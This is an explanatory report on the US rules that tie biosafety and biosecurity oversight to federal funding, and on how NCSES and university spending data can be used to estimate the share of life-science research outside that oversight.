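# Measuring the share of US life-science and biological AI research outside federal oversight

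## What counts as outside federal oversight

The United States oversees risky biological research mainly by attaching conditions to federal funding. A university that accepts a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, must follow safety and security rules. Most of these rules do not apply to a company that pays for its own experiments. Work funded by foundations, states, foreign sponsors or universities themselves can also fall outside federal oversight. No federal agency publishes a figure for how much research does. Existing estimates count different things (dollars, laboratories, papers, or AI models trained on biological data) and apply different rules to decide what falls outside oversight, so one careful estimate can be 10% and another 40% even when both rely on the same facts.

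The United States has no single law covering biosafety (keeping people safe from pathogens) and biosecurity (keeping pathogens from people who would misuse them). The closest equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a fixed list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the overall system as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. Its earlier report, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), says that apart from the select agent rules, federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. There are exceptions, and they considerably change the share of research that counts as outside federal oversight.

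### How federal money carries rules

Funding-linked oversight consists of rules that bind a researcher or institution because it accepts federal research money. *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), testimony to a Senate committee by a former head of NIH's science policy office, explains that NIH has no statutory power to enforce its guidance as regulation, so it writes the guidance into the terms of its awards. The institution holds the award, rather than the individual scientist, and can lose its funding or be barred from future awards for a breach. Institutions therefore tend to follow award terms as if they were law. Award terms also give force to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the federal manual that defines the four biosafety levels of laboratory containment, although its editors describe it as purely advisory.

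The oldest of them, the NIH Guidelines, dates from 1976. It covers work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that has been spliced together or made artificially, and requires a local expert panel, the institutional biosafety committee, to oversee nearly all such work. Under *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a chapter of NIH's grants policy, the Guidelines are a grant term that applies to every relevant project at an organisation receiving NIH support for this kind of work, including projects NIH does not fund. Wolinetz calls this a "reach through" effect. For example, a virologist with a foundation grant must follow the Guidelines at a university where colleagues hold NIH grants for recombinant work, but would not have to for the same experiment at a company with no NIH support.

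A rule with institution-wide reach applies to all relevant research at an institution that takes federal money, whoever funds the project, while a rule with project-level reach applies only to the projects that federal money funds. Much of the confusion about which research falls outside oversight comes from failing to distinguish the two.

Even the NIH Guidelines do not cover all research at a funded institution. Only NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid work triggers them, not a grant from another agency or an NIH grant for something unrelated. They also exclude experiments on unmodified pathogens, though many biosafety committees review these under local policy. In August 2026, NIH proposed changing both limits. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the Guidelines with a policy on laboratory research involving biohazards generally, including natural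 disease-causing microbes. The policy would also apply to non-NIH-funded research at any institution that receives any NIH funding. Comments closed on 19 October. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the draft as under consideration in late November.

A second set of rules deals with misuse and with deliberately enhanced pathogens. It began with policies of 2012 and 2014 on dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Years of argument over how to define such work ended in a compromise that covered seven types of experiment with 15 select agents and toxins. The funding agency and the institution both reviewed these experiments. Researchers working on any other agent could ignore the policy, and Wolinetz notes that this invited "checkbox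 compliance", though some institutions voluntarily looked beyond the list.

The 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens grew out of a separate dispute over NIH-funded experiments that made H5N1 avian influenza more transmissible between mammals. The White House science office recommended that departments review such proposals before deciding whether to fund them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent, built a review process under that guidance. In practice, the review covered only proposals for HHS funding, not all federally funded research.

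A 2024 policy then combined oversight of dual use research of concern (DURC), which became Category 1, with oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens, which became Category 2. Category 1 covered a much longer list of agents than the earlier DURC policy. For research without federal funding, the new policy encouraged voluntary adoption of the same oversight. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement.

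*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), a study based on a workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, describes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 as applying only to federally funded research. That is a fair summary of all but the 2014 policy, which covered work with the 15 listed agents at any institution receiving federal life-science money, even if the particular project had none. Institution-wide coverage in these policies therefore predates the current policy, and the 2024 policy was narrower than the 2014 policy in this respect.

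The current policy is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It replaces its four predecessors but leaves the NIH Guidelines in force. It also drops lists of agents and instead defines the research it covers by outcome. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. Work that could lead to such a result counts as "potential DGOF".

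Different duties in this one document have different reach:

- Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research, and may fund potential DGOF research only after an independent panel has reviewed it. Both provisions have project-level reach.
- An institution that takes federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays, and must report nonfederal cases each year. These duties have institution-wide reach.
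- The policy "strongly encourages" institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later.

If a private foundation pays for a DGOF experiment at a large research university, the university must identify the experiment, have a procedure for dealing with it, and report it. But the prohibition applies only to federal funding, so it does not cover this experiment. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the country would take new legislation, and privately funded research is left to an interagency working group.

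CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, described the policy as currently affecting only federally supported research. That is correct for the ban but too narrow for the rest of the policy. It would also be a mistake to treat the whole private sector as uncovered, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes companies, partnerships and sole proprietorships. A biotechnology firm with one federal life-science grant must therefore meet the institution-wide duties for its entire life-science programme. A firm whose only federal money is a contract for battery research has no duties under the policy, because it takes no federal life-science money, but it also falls outside the policy's encouragement, which is for institutions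 with no federal funding at all.

The prohibition does not cover most purely computational (in silico) work, even when it is federally funded, which matters for counting AI models.

Much of this has yet to be put into practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that passed the policy on to grantees, gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance, which ended in mid-November. In late November Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for the guidance. NIH is keeping the potential DGOF projects it has already identified on hold. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science money, which is a serious threat to a medical school but not to a company that never applies for such money.

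One more funding-linked rule concerns purchases. In 2024 the White House set out a framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR is the federal health preparedness office), which made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow it. A stricter version followed on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which screen both the sequence and the customer, from July 2027 for the DNA itself and from October 2027 for the benchtop machines that print it. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can go on buying where they like, hence the title of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

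### Rules that apply whoever pays

Select agent law is the strongest rule that applies regardless of who funds the research. Congress passed the two governing statutes in 2002, after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the regulations took effect in 2003. They cover close to 70 pathogens and toxins. Anyone working with a listed agent must do so in a registered facility, and each person with access must be individually screened and approved. The facility must also have biosafety, security and incident response plans. Violations bring fines and criminal penalties. The July 2026 policy does not change these requirements.

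The select agent programme's weakness is that it relies on a list. As Wolinetz points out, a list is slow to include new threats, and the programme selects agents for their usefulness to a terrorist, not for whether an altered strain could start a pandemic. A laboratory can do worrying experiments on an unlisted virus without being subject to the select agent rules.

Three other bodies of law also apply regardless of funding:

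- Importers of infectious material need permits, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for human pathogens and from the Department of Agriculture for animal and plant pathogens.
- Export controls require a licence before certain agents, equipment and technical information go abroad.
- Worker safety law obliges employers to protect their staff, laboratory staff included.

States and cities sometimes add requirements of their own, though these are not federal.

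These rules mostly govern who may hold a pathogen, where it may travel and how well staff are protected. DURC and DGOF review is meant to assess whether an experiment is worth its risk, but no universal rule requires that assessment outside the select agent programme. A company that obtains an unlisted virus from a domestic supplier, modifies it with its own money and exports nothing may have few obligations beyond its duties as an employer.

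More research falls outside funding-linked oversight than outside all federal oversight. For example, a private laboratory that works only on select agents with its own money is outside the first but not the second. The size of the difference depends on what counts as oversight. If worker safety law counts, hardly any organised research is outside federal oversight, because nearly every company has employees. But most people who worry about uncovered research mean work that no rule written for dangerous biology covers.

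### The uncovered share as a fraction

The uncovered share is the part of a stated total that a stated rule does not reach, divided by that total:

uncovered share = units the rule does not reach ÷ all units in the total

Calculating the share of research outside federal oversight requires a unit to count, a total to divide by, and a rule to test each unit against. Readers cannot check a percentage or compare it with another unless they know all three.

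Suppose the country has 100 pathogen projects. Federal agencies pay for 60. Another 25 have nonfederal funding but take place at institutions that receive federal life-science money for other work. The last 15 are at institutions that take no federal money, and 5 of those involve select agents.

The uncovered share of the same 100 projects depends on which rules count as oversight. A project-level rule covers only the 60 federal projects, leaving 40% uncovered. An institution-wide rule also covers the 25 nonfederal projects at funded institutions, leaving 15%. Adding select agent law to the institution-wide rule covers 5 more projects, leaving 10%.

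The other two choices change the number just as much. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each federal project costs $1 million and each nonfederal project costs $3 million, for a total of $180 million.

| Rule tested | Projects not reached | Share of all 100 projects | Share of the 40 nonfederal projects | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project-level reach | 40 | 40% | 100% | 67% |
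| Institution-wide reach | 15 | 15% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Institution-wide reach plus select agent law | 10 | 10% | 25% | 17% |

Counting organisations instead of projects would give yet another figure. If the 15 projects at unfunded institutions belong to 15 small companies, and ten universities run the other 85, then an institution-wide rule does not cover 60% of organisations, though it leaves out only 15% of projects.

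Real rules match these rows only roughly. The July 2026 funding ban and its outside review belong in the first row, and the duty to evaluate all research belongs in the second. The NIH Guidelines also apply institution-wide, but they would leave out more than 15 projects, because some of the 85 would involve no recombinant work and some would be at institutions with no NIH support for it. The third row combines different kinds of protection. Select agent law protects the 5 projects against theft and careless handling, but it does not require the DGOF evaluation counted in the second row. Neither rule covers the remaining 10% of projects, while the share without DGOF evaluation is still 15%.

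The rule being tested can also change the total. If agencies and grantees comply fully with the ban on federal funding for DGOF research, any DGOF research left in the country will by definition have nonfederal funding. Its uncovered share under project-level reach will then be 100%, even if the amount of such research has fallen to almost nothing. Some of the work might also move. The biosafety staff in the study by Gillum and colleagues feared that rules tied to federal money would push research towards less regulated places, and the Congressional Research Service raised the same possibility about cutting off funds. Neither source counts projects that have moved, so for now this possibility is little more than a reason to put a date on any estimate.

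Being uncovered is a legal condition and a poor guide to how a laboratory behaves. Companies can follow the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, and Wolinetz cites a suggestion that many do, although its source is a 2004 National Research Council report. A DNA supplier with both federal and private customers may screen them all. Conversely, covered research is not always closely watched. Wolinetz thinks it is unclear whether NIH could enforce its Guidelines on work it does not fund.

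Research statistics can be sorted by who funds the work or by who performs it, and the results differ. When a drug company sponsors a study at a university, the funder is a business and the performer is a university. When the Defense Department pays a biotechnology firm to develop a vaccine, the funder is the government and the performer is a business. A table of research performed by business will therefore include some work that is subject to federal terms and omit industry-sponsored university research that is not.

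Project-level reach depends on who funds the project, so a breakdown by funder is enough to estimate it, at least roughly. Institution-wide reach depends on who performs the research and whether that performer also takes federal life-science money for something else, which a breakdown by performer does not show. In the invented example, whether the performer takes such money separates the 25 projects from the 15. Someone who knew only that 40 of the 100 projects had nonfederal funding could report the 40% but could not calculate the 15%.

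## National spending accounts and the growth of the private share

The fullest breakdown of American research by funder comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that runs the main US surveys of research spending. Its accounts show who paid for research, so they apply most directly to rules that cover only federally funded projects. For those rules, the uncovered share of dollars is the nonfederal share, which in 2024 was about 81% for all US research and development and about 60% for basic research. Neither figure is specific to biology, and deriving a life-science figure from them takes several assumptions.

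### How NCSES builds the totals

NCSES publishes an annual series called National Patterns of R&D Resources (R&D is research and development). It combines separate surveys of the organisations that carry out research:

- Companies with ten or more US employees answer the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which NCSES runs jointly with the Census Bureau. Smaller firms answer a different questionnaire, the Annual Business Survey.
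- Universities answer the Higher Education Research and Development Survey.
- Federal agencies report what their own laboratories spend and what they commit to outside researchers. The research centres that the government funds but others manage have a survey of their own.
- Nonprofit research organisations are the weakest part. NCSES estimates some of their spending from a handful of surveys, one of them from 1996–97.

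Nearly all the figures come from the organizations that perform the research, such as universities and companies, which report what they spent on it in the year and where the money came from. NCSES adds up this spending, then groups it by source to get each funder's total. If NIH gives a university $1 million, that money appears once, as research that a university performed and the federal government funded.

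NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) puts estimated US R&D spending for 2024 at $993 billion, or $792 billion in constant 2017 dollars, which adjust for inflation. In constant dollars, business funded $592 billion and the federal government funded $148 billion. The remaining $52 billion, approximately, came from universities' own funds, nonprofits, and state and local governments.

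These totals count foreign companies as business funders. Foreign companies paid for $26 billion of the R&D that companies carried out in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, and most of that came from foreign parents of US subsidiaries. The headline numbers don't list foreign sponsorship separately, so they can't be used to measure it as its own gap in oversight.

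The 2024 total is an estimate because it relies heavily on companies' projections of what they would spend. Those projections seem to have been accurate. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), a report that NCSES prepares for the board of the National Science Foundation, used them to estimate business R&D at $769 billion. The survey result for 2024 was later published as $765 billion, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a data series from a nonprofit that follows state technology policy. The $765 billion excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which perform about $6 billion of R&D a year, so the two figures nearly match. SSTI also reports 6.9% growth since 2023, which implies a 2023 figure of about $716 billion. NCSES originally published $722 billion, so it has probably revised the 2023 figure downwards.

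### The trend since 1953

Federal R&D spending peaked at 1.86% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1964, at the height of the space programme, while business spending stayed below 1% throughout the 1960s. Business has funded more R&D than the federal government since 1980. By 2024, federal spending had fallen to 0.63% of GDP and business spending had reached 2.54%.

In constant dollars, federal R&D spending grew by about a fifth between 2014 and 2024, while business R&D spending grew by nearly four fifths. The nonfederal share therefore rose mainly because companies increased their spending faster, and the amount of research subject to federal terms rose too. The series ends before the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026, which could change this pattern.

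The federal share of funding for R&D that companies perform also fell, from about 11% in 2011 to about 4% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research described in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). Federal contracts have always been one of the few ways that rules tied to federal funding come to apply in company laboratories, and they now cover a much smaller share of company research spending.

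### What happens when development is left out

R&D statistics are divided into three kinds of work. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no immediate commercial use in mind. Applied research aims to solve a specific problem. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products or processes. Development accounts for about two thirds of all US R&D, and business pays for most of it, so including it sharply raises the private share.

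| What is counted | Federal | Business | Other nonfederal | All nonfederal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D, 2024 | 19% | 75% | 7% | 81% |
| Development only, 2023 | 11% | 88% | 1% | 89% |
| Basic and applied research, 2023 | 34% | 50% | 16% | 66% |
| Basic research only, 2024 | 40% | 34% | 26% | 60% |

The development row is total R&D minus research in the NCSES figures. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

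The research rows are probably the better guide to risky biology, since most DGOF experiments would count as basic or applied research. But a company that grows a virus through many generations to produce a vaccine strain could reasonably report the work as development.

Business funded 38% of US basic and applied research in 2010 and 50% in 2022, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*. Over the same period, the federal share fell from 45% to 34%, and the share from all other sources fell from 17% to 16%. In constant dollars, business funding rose from $65 billion to $123 billion. Federal funding also rose, but more slowly, from $78 billion to $85 billion, and funding from all other sources rose from $30 billion to $39 billion.

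This comparison is accurate but depends heavily on its starting year. In the same NCSES table, which goes back to 1953, the business share had already reached 49% in 1997. It then fell to 35% in 2002, recovered to about 40%, and dropped to 34% in 2009, during the recession. Measured from 1997 instead of 2010, the business share has hardly changed. The federal share still fell, from 39% to 34%, but universities, nonprofits and states made up most of the difference.

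Some of this movement may not be real. Between 2001 and 2002, business funding for research fell by almost a third in constant dollars, although total US R&D in current dollars hardly changed and development rose. Companies probably began to classify the same work differently. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) warns that survey questionnaires changed before 2010 to improve how respondents sorted their R&D by type, so small movements in the older data may mean little. The data since 2010 are more consistent, and they show a large and steady rise in the business share.

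Business has also funded a growing share of basic research, from a lower starting point. It paid for 21% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. Over the same period, the federal share fell from 52% to 40%, again while federal spending grew in constant dollars. The federal government paid for most basic research every year from 1953 to 2012, and for less than half every year since.

Universities performed 48% of basic research in 2024, and companies performed 32%. Companies also performed 65% of applied research and 91% of development. (The board's 2026 report first printed the applied research figure as 6%, which NCSES (2026) corrected in June.) Much nonfederal basic research therefore takes place at universities, where rules that apply to the whole institution may cover it.

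### The 2023 break in the business series

In 2023 some companies reviewed what they had been reporting as R&D and removed spending that did not meet the survey's definition. NCSES describes the resulting drop as meaningful and considers the lower figures more accurate. But it did not revise the data for earlier years, so figures from 2023 onwards are not strictly comparable with those before.

The effect is visible in growth rates. Hughes reported in *Business R&D Performance in the United States Nears $700 Billion in 2022* that business R&D grew by 14.8% in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. In 2023 it grew by 4.4%. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* reports constant-dollar growth of $38 billion in 2022 and an estimated $10 billion in 2023. The slower growth is not a sign that companies suddenly lost interest in research.

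The effect on the private share is smaller. If business R&D would have grown by $38 billion in 2023 had companies not changed their reporting, the change removed about $28 billion, less than 5% of business R&D, and lowered the business share of all US R&D by about one percentage point. This is only a rough estimate, since growth might have slowed anyway.

The change's effect on the longer trend is less clear. If companies had been over-reporting by a constant proportion since 2010, the rise in their share up to 2022 is about right and only the level is a little high. If the over-reporting grew over time, part of the rise is spurious. The change also makes it difficult to interpret the apparent levelling-off between 2022 and 2023, when the business share of basic and applied research stayed at 50%.

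### A life-science estimate by payer

NCSES does not break its national R&D totals down by field across all sectors. Companies report their R&D by industry and by a few technologies, such as biotechnology. Universities report by academic field, and federal agencies report by the field of the research they commit money to. Any life-science total has to combine these different categories, so it is only an estimate.

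The most detailed figures on who pays for business R&D are for 2022. Pharmaceutical and medicine manufacturers performed $116.1 billion of R&D in the United States that year, according to the National Science Board. They paid for $104.7 billion of it themselves. Foreign companies paid for $8.2 billion and other US companies for $2.4 billion. The federal government paid for $0.7 billion, or 0.6%, a much smaller share than in business generally.

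Contract laboratories and many young biotechnology firms belong to the scientific R&D services industry, which performed $39.6 billion of R&D in 2022. The industry also includes engineering and physical science firms, so the estimate should include only the $17.5 billion of its R&D that counts as biotechnology. The federal government is a more important customer in this industry, paying for about 13% of its R&D. If the same proportion applies to the biotechnology part, federal funding for that part comes to $2.2 billion.

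Universities spent $62.2 billion on life-science R&D in fiscal 2023. That year, federal agencies committed $43.7 billion to life-science research, 81% of it from the Department of Health and Human Services.

These four amounts add up to $239.5 billion, which is too high because federal money is counted twice. An agency reports a grant when it commits the money, and the university or company that receives the grant reports the same money when it spends it. The largest overlap is at universities, where federal sources pay for 55% of research across all fields. If that share holds for life sciences, $34.2 billion of the universities' $62.2 billion is already in the agencies' figure.

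| Component | Reported total ($ billion) | Federal money to remove | Nonfederal money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical manufacturers, 2022 | 116.1 | 0.7 | 115.4 |
| Biotechnology in R&D services, 2022 | 17.5 | 2.2 | 15.2 |
| University life sciences, fiscal 2023 | 62.2 | 34.2 | 28.0 |
| Federal life-science research, fiscal 2023 | 43.7 | – | – |
| Sum | 239.5 | 37.2 | 158.6 |

Removing the $37.2 billion leaves $202.3 billion, of which $158.6 billion (78%) is nonfederal. Without this correction, treating all university and company research as nonfederal would give 82%.

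It is easy to double count in two other ways with these sources. The first is to add the pharmaceutical industry's R&D to the national figure for biotechnology R&D, which was $117.1 billion in 2022. Drug makers performed $87.3 billion of that biotechnology work, so the sum would count it twice. The second involves contract research. When a drug company hires an outside laboratory, the company's financial accounts show the payment as R&D, and the laboratory reports the same work in the BERD Survey. The survey counts the work once because it counts what each company performs, but adding drug companies' published R&D budgets to the survey's figure for R&D services would count the work twice. US companies paid firms in the R&D services industry $18.6 billion in 2022, for work in all fields.

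The 78% depends on several choices, and changing them gives a range:

- For a low figure, count only biotechnology R&D in business and subtract all the federal money that went to the pharmaceutical and R&D services industries. Then assume that federal sources pay for 60% of university life science. Finally, raise the federal amount to about $51 billion, because the $43.7 billion leaves out development, which was about 15% of federal life-science R&D in fiscal 2024. The nonfederal share is then about 73% of a $188 billion total.
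- For a high figure, count pharmaceuticals plus all biotechnology R&D in other industries, and assume that federal sources pay for only half of university life science. Add the $17 billion or so that nonprofit research organisations receive from nonfederal sources, as though all of it went to life science. The share is then about 81% of $235 billion.

A reasonable range is therefore 73% to 81%, and more recent data do not change it much. Business R&D in biotechnology rose 16% to $136 billion in 2023, while business R&D as a whole rose 4.4%. In fiscal 2024, universities spent about $67 billion on life sciences and federal agencies committed $46 billion to life-science R&D. Combining these figures, with biotechnology as the only business component, again gives about 78%.

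A study by Chandra and colleagues, described by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025), put the biopharmaceutical industry's R&D at $276 billion in 2021, 170% above a commonly cited figure. The usual estimates rely on large listed companies with products on the market. Chandra and colleagues also included privately held companies and companies whose products are still in development. Using their estimate in place of the business figures above would raise the nonfederal share to about 87%. But corporate accounts generally cover research worldwide, while NCSES counts only work done in the United States, so $276 billion is best treated as a ceiling.

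The BERD Survey also has weaknesses. Only 71% of the companies in its sample gave a complete response in 2023, and statisticians infer the missing answers from other data, a process called imputation. For scientific R&D services in 2022, imputation and reweighting account for more than half of the estimate. This is a problem because that category includes contract laboratories, one of the places where privately funded pathogen work might happen.

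Leaving out development changes the nonfederal share more than any of these choices. Research makes up 21% of business R&D across all industries. If that holds for drug and biotechnology companies, their $130.6 billion of nonfederal R&D includes about $27 billion of research. Universities devote about 90% of their R&D to research, so their nonfederal life-science R&D includes about $25 billion of research. With federal research money at $43.7 billion, the nonfederal share drops from 78% to about 55%. If research is twice as large a share of R&D at drug and biotechnology companies as it is across all industries, the nonfederal share is about 65%.

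All these percentages assume a rule that covers only federally funded projects. An institution-wide rule would also cover nonfederal research at universities that take federal life-science money. If nearly all university research takes place at such institutions, the uncovered share of the $202.3 billion falls to at most 65%, which is the companies' part. The share could be far lower, because an institution-wide rule would also cover any company with even one federal life-science grant. The BERD figures show how much federal money each industry received, but not how many of its companies received any. A handful of awards to the largest drug makers could shift tens of billions of dollars from uncovered to covered without changing who pays for the research.

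### Earlier tallies for medicine

Medical researchers have been making similar estimates for medicine as a whole for years. The best known, *Funding of US Biomedical Research, 2003–2008* (Dorsey et al., 2010, *JAMA*), combined figures from federal agencies, state and local governments, charities and industry. It put total funding at $101 billion in 2007, with industry paying 58% and the federal government 33%.

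Moses and colleagues (2015) extended the series in *The Anatomy of Medical Research*. They found that industry's share of medical research spending rose from 46% in 1994 to 58% in 2012, when the total was about $117 billion. They also found that, over the same period, industry shifted its spending away from early-stage research and towards medical devices, bioengineered drugs and late-stage clinical trials.

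Research!America, which lobbies for medical research funding, has produced later tallies. Its *U.S. Investments in Medical and Health Research and Development, 2016–2020* (2022) put the 2020 total at about $245 billion, with industry paying for about two thirds and federal agencies for about a quarter. The federal share may have been higher than usual that year because emergency pandemic money increased federal health research.

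These figures rise from 46% in 1994 to 58% in 2012 and 66% in 2020. The upward direction is probably right, since the NCSES accounts also show private funding growing faster than federal funding over the last decade. But the tallies use different sources and don't define medical research the same way, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Research!America's federal share fits the life-science estimate above, in which federal money is between 19% and 27% of the total. This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because most estimates of this kind draw on overlapping government and industry data.

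### Why dollars are a poor guide to pathogen work

Most of the private money in these totals pays for work that doesn't involve pathogens. A late-stage trial of a cholesterol drug can involve thousands of patients at hundreds of hospitals, and its whole cost counts as R&D. An experiment that makes a virus more transmissible might need a few scientists, some animals and time in a high-containment laboratory, so one large trial can add more to the spending total than all such experiments in the country combined.

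The published NCSES tables distinguish pharmaceuticals from software and life sciences from physics, but not virology from cardiology, or work with live pathogens from work with patient records. They also do not record biosafety levels. The data on biological AI models are no better, as drug makers classed only $0.2 billion of their 2022 R&D as artificial intelligence.

The overall nonfederal share in the national accounts is compatible with very different nonfederal shares of pathogen research, which is the figure that matters here. In the estimate of $43.7 billion in federal money and $158.6 billion in nonfederal money, the nonfederal share of life-science spending is 78%. If a hypothetical 2% of each went to pathogen research, the nonfederal share of that research would also be 78%. If the federal proportion stayed at 2% but the nonfederal proportion were 0.2%, because most company money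 goes to trials, the share would be 27%. With a nonfederal proportion of 0.05%, it would be 8%.

Dollar totals also mostly reflect large companies, because firms with 250 or more US employees perform 91% of business R&D. These companies have legal departments, insurers and often federal contracts, whereas a start-up with 15 employees and a rented laboratory may have none of those. The survey covers such a start-up if it spends at least $50,000 a year on R&D, but its spending is a tiny part of a total of more than $700 billion. A hundred such firms spending $5 million each would add $0.5 billion, about 0.3% of the nonfederal life-science money in the estimate, even if all of them worked on dangerous viruses.

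## Nonfederal money inside university laboratories

NCSES publishes life-science spending by funder only for universities, so estimates for them require much less guesswork than estimates for companies. Universities spent $66.8 billion on life-science R&D in fiscal 2024. The federal government paid for 55% of it, which matches the share assumed in the national estimate. Nearly all of the other 45% went to institutions that also take federal life-science money. A rule that covers only federally funded projects therefore misses a large minority of university life-science research. Extending the rule to all research at institutions that take federal life-science money would cover nearly all of it.

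### What universities report

The figures come from the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey. For fiscal 2024, NCSES (2025) sent it to all 925 universities and colleges it knew to spend at least $150,000 a year on research. Participation is voluntary (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), but 95% of institutions responded, and NCSES had to estimate only 0.4% of the spending. The 681 larger spenders broke down their research spending by field and source. The other 244, which had each spent less than $1 million the year before, filled in a short form without that detail, so the life-science figures exclude them.

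Each university reports what it spent on research during its fiscal year, which usually runs from July to June. It divides the total among six sources: the federal government, state and local government, business, nonprofit organisations, the university's own funds, and all other sources. Federal money that arrives through another university still counts as federal. The total excludes construction and any training grants not tied to a research project.

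When one university passes part of a grant to another, both report the money, so it is counted twice. Universities received $6.0 billion this way in fiscal 2024, about 5% of the total for all fields. If the proportion were the same in life science and all of the passed-on money were federal, removing the duplicates would raise the nonfederal share from 45% to 48%.

### Who pays for university life science

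The 2010 column below comes from NSF's *Higher Education Research and Development* (2012), and the 2024 column from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Source | Fiscal 2010 ($ billion) | Share | Fiscal 2024 ($ billion) | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 21.7 | 62% | 36.6 | 55% | 69% |
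| Universities' own funds | 6.1 | 18% | 16.1 | 24% | 164% |
| Business | 1.8 | 5% | 4.3 | 6% | 135% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 2.5 | 7% | 4.1 | 6% | 66% |
| State and local government | 2.1 | 6% | 3.5 | 5% | 63% |
| Other | 0.6 | 2% | 2.2 | 3% | 244% |
| All nonfederal | 13.2 | 38% | 30.2 | 45% | 129% |
| Total | 34.9 | 100% | 66.8 | 100% | 91% |

Universities supplied $10.0 billion of the $17.0 billion increase in nonfederal money. Companies remain a minor source, and about three quarters of their 2024 funding went to the health sciences, the field that includes most clinical research.

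The nonfederal share also varies by field. In the biological and biomedical sciences, which probably include most basic work on microbes, it was 39% in 2024, compared with 31% in 2010, though the comparison is approximate because NCSES revised its field definitions in 2016. In agricultural sciences it was 64%, partly because states pay for nearly a quarter of the work. Research on animal and plant diseases may therefore have a higher nonfederal share than research on human diseases, but the survey does not separate out pathogen research in any field.

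Fiscal 2010 is an awkward starting point for two reasons. First, universities were spending $2.7 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus law, which temporarily raised the federal share. Without that money, the nonfederal share of life science funding in 2010 would have been about 40% or 41%, depending on how much of the money went to life science. Second, universities differed in what they reported as their own spending. Some included every account designated for research, while others included only internal projects that had won a competition and had a detailed budget. In 2012 NCSES told them to use the broader definition, which probably raised the reported total.

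The yearly figures for all fields suggest that these two effects matter. The nonfederal share rose from 39% in 2010 to 44% in 2014 and 47% in 2018, then fell to 45% in 2024, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). More than half of the rise to 2018 came in the first four years, while the stimulus money was running out and universities were adjusting to the new instructions. Universities rely more on nonfederal money than they did in 2010, but the shift is smaller than the table implies, and it had stopped well before the recent federal cuts.

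### What counts as a university's own money

The $16.1 billion from universities' own funds is more than half of all nonfederal life-science money on campus, and some of it supports federal projects. For all fields together, NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures* divides this category into three parts:

- Research that the university pays for itself, at $21.2 billion.
- Cost sharing, at $1.8 billion, which is money a university commits to a project that an outside sponsor also funds.
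- Unrecovered indirect costs, at $7.1 billion. Indirect costs are overheads such as buildings, electricity and administration. A university negotiates an overhead rate with the government, and when a sponsor pays less than that rate, the university records the shortfall as its own contribution.

Suppose a project's full overhead is $500,000 and the sponsor pays $200,000. The university then reports the remaining $300,000 as its own spending, although that money funds no separate experiment. If the sponsor is NIH, the whole project is subject to federal terms, including the part that appears in the survey as nonfederal.

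Cost sharing and unrecovered overhead make up 30% of universities' own funds across all fields. If the proportion is the same in life science, they come to $4.8 billion. Treating the full amount as support for federal projects would lower the nonfederal share of university life-science research from 45% to 38%. Dividing it among outside sponsors in proportion to their spending gives 40%. The true figure is probably a little higher than that, since many foundations pay less overhead than the government does and so leave universities with larger shortfalls.

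The data also undercount institutions' own research spending. About 6% of institutions could not report what they spent on start-up packages for new professors, seed money for new ideas, or bridge funding, which keeps a laboratory going between grants. About 7% could not identify other departmental money set aside for research, and the two groups may overlap. These funds might pay for an experiment with no outside sponsor, but so few institutions are affected that the missing amount is unlikely to change the overall share much.

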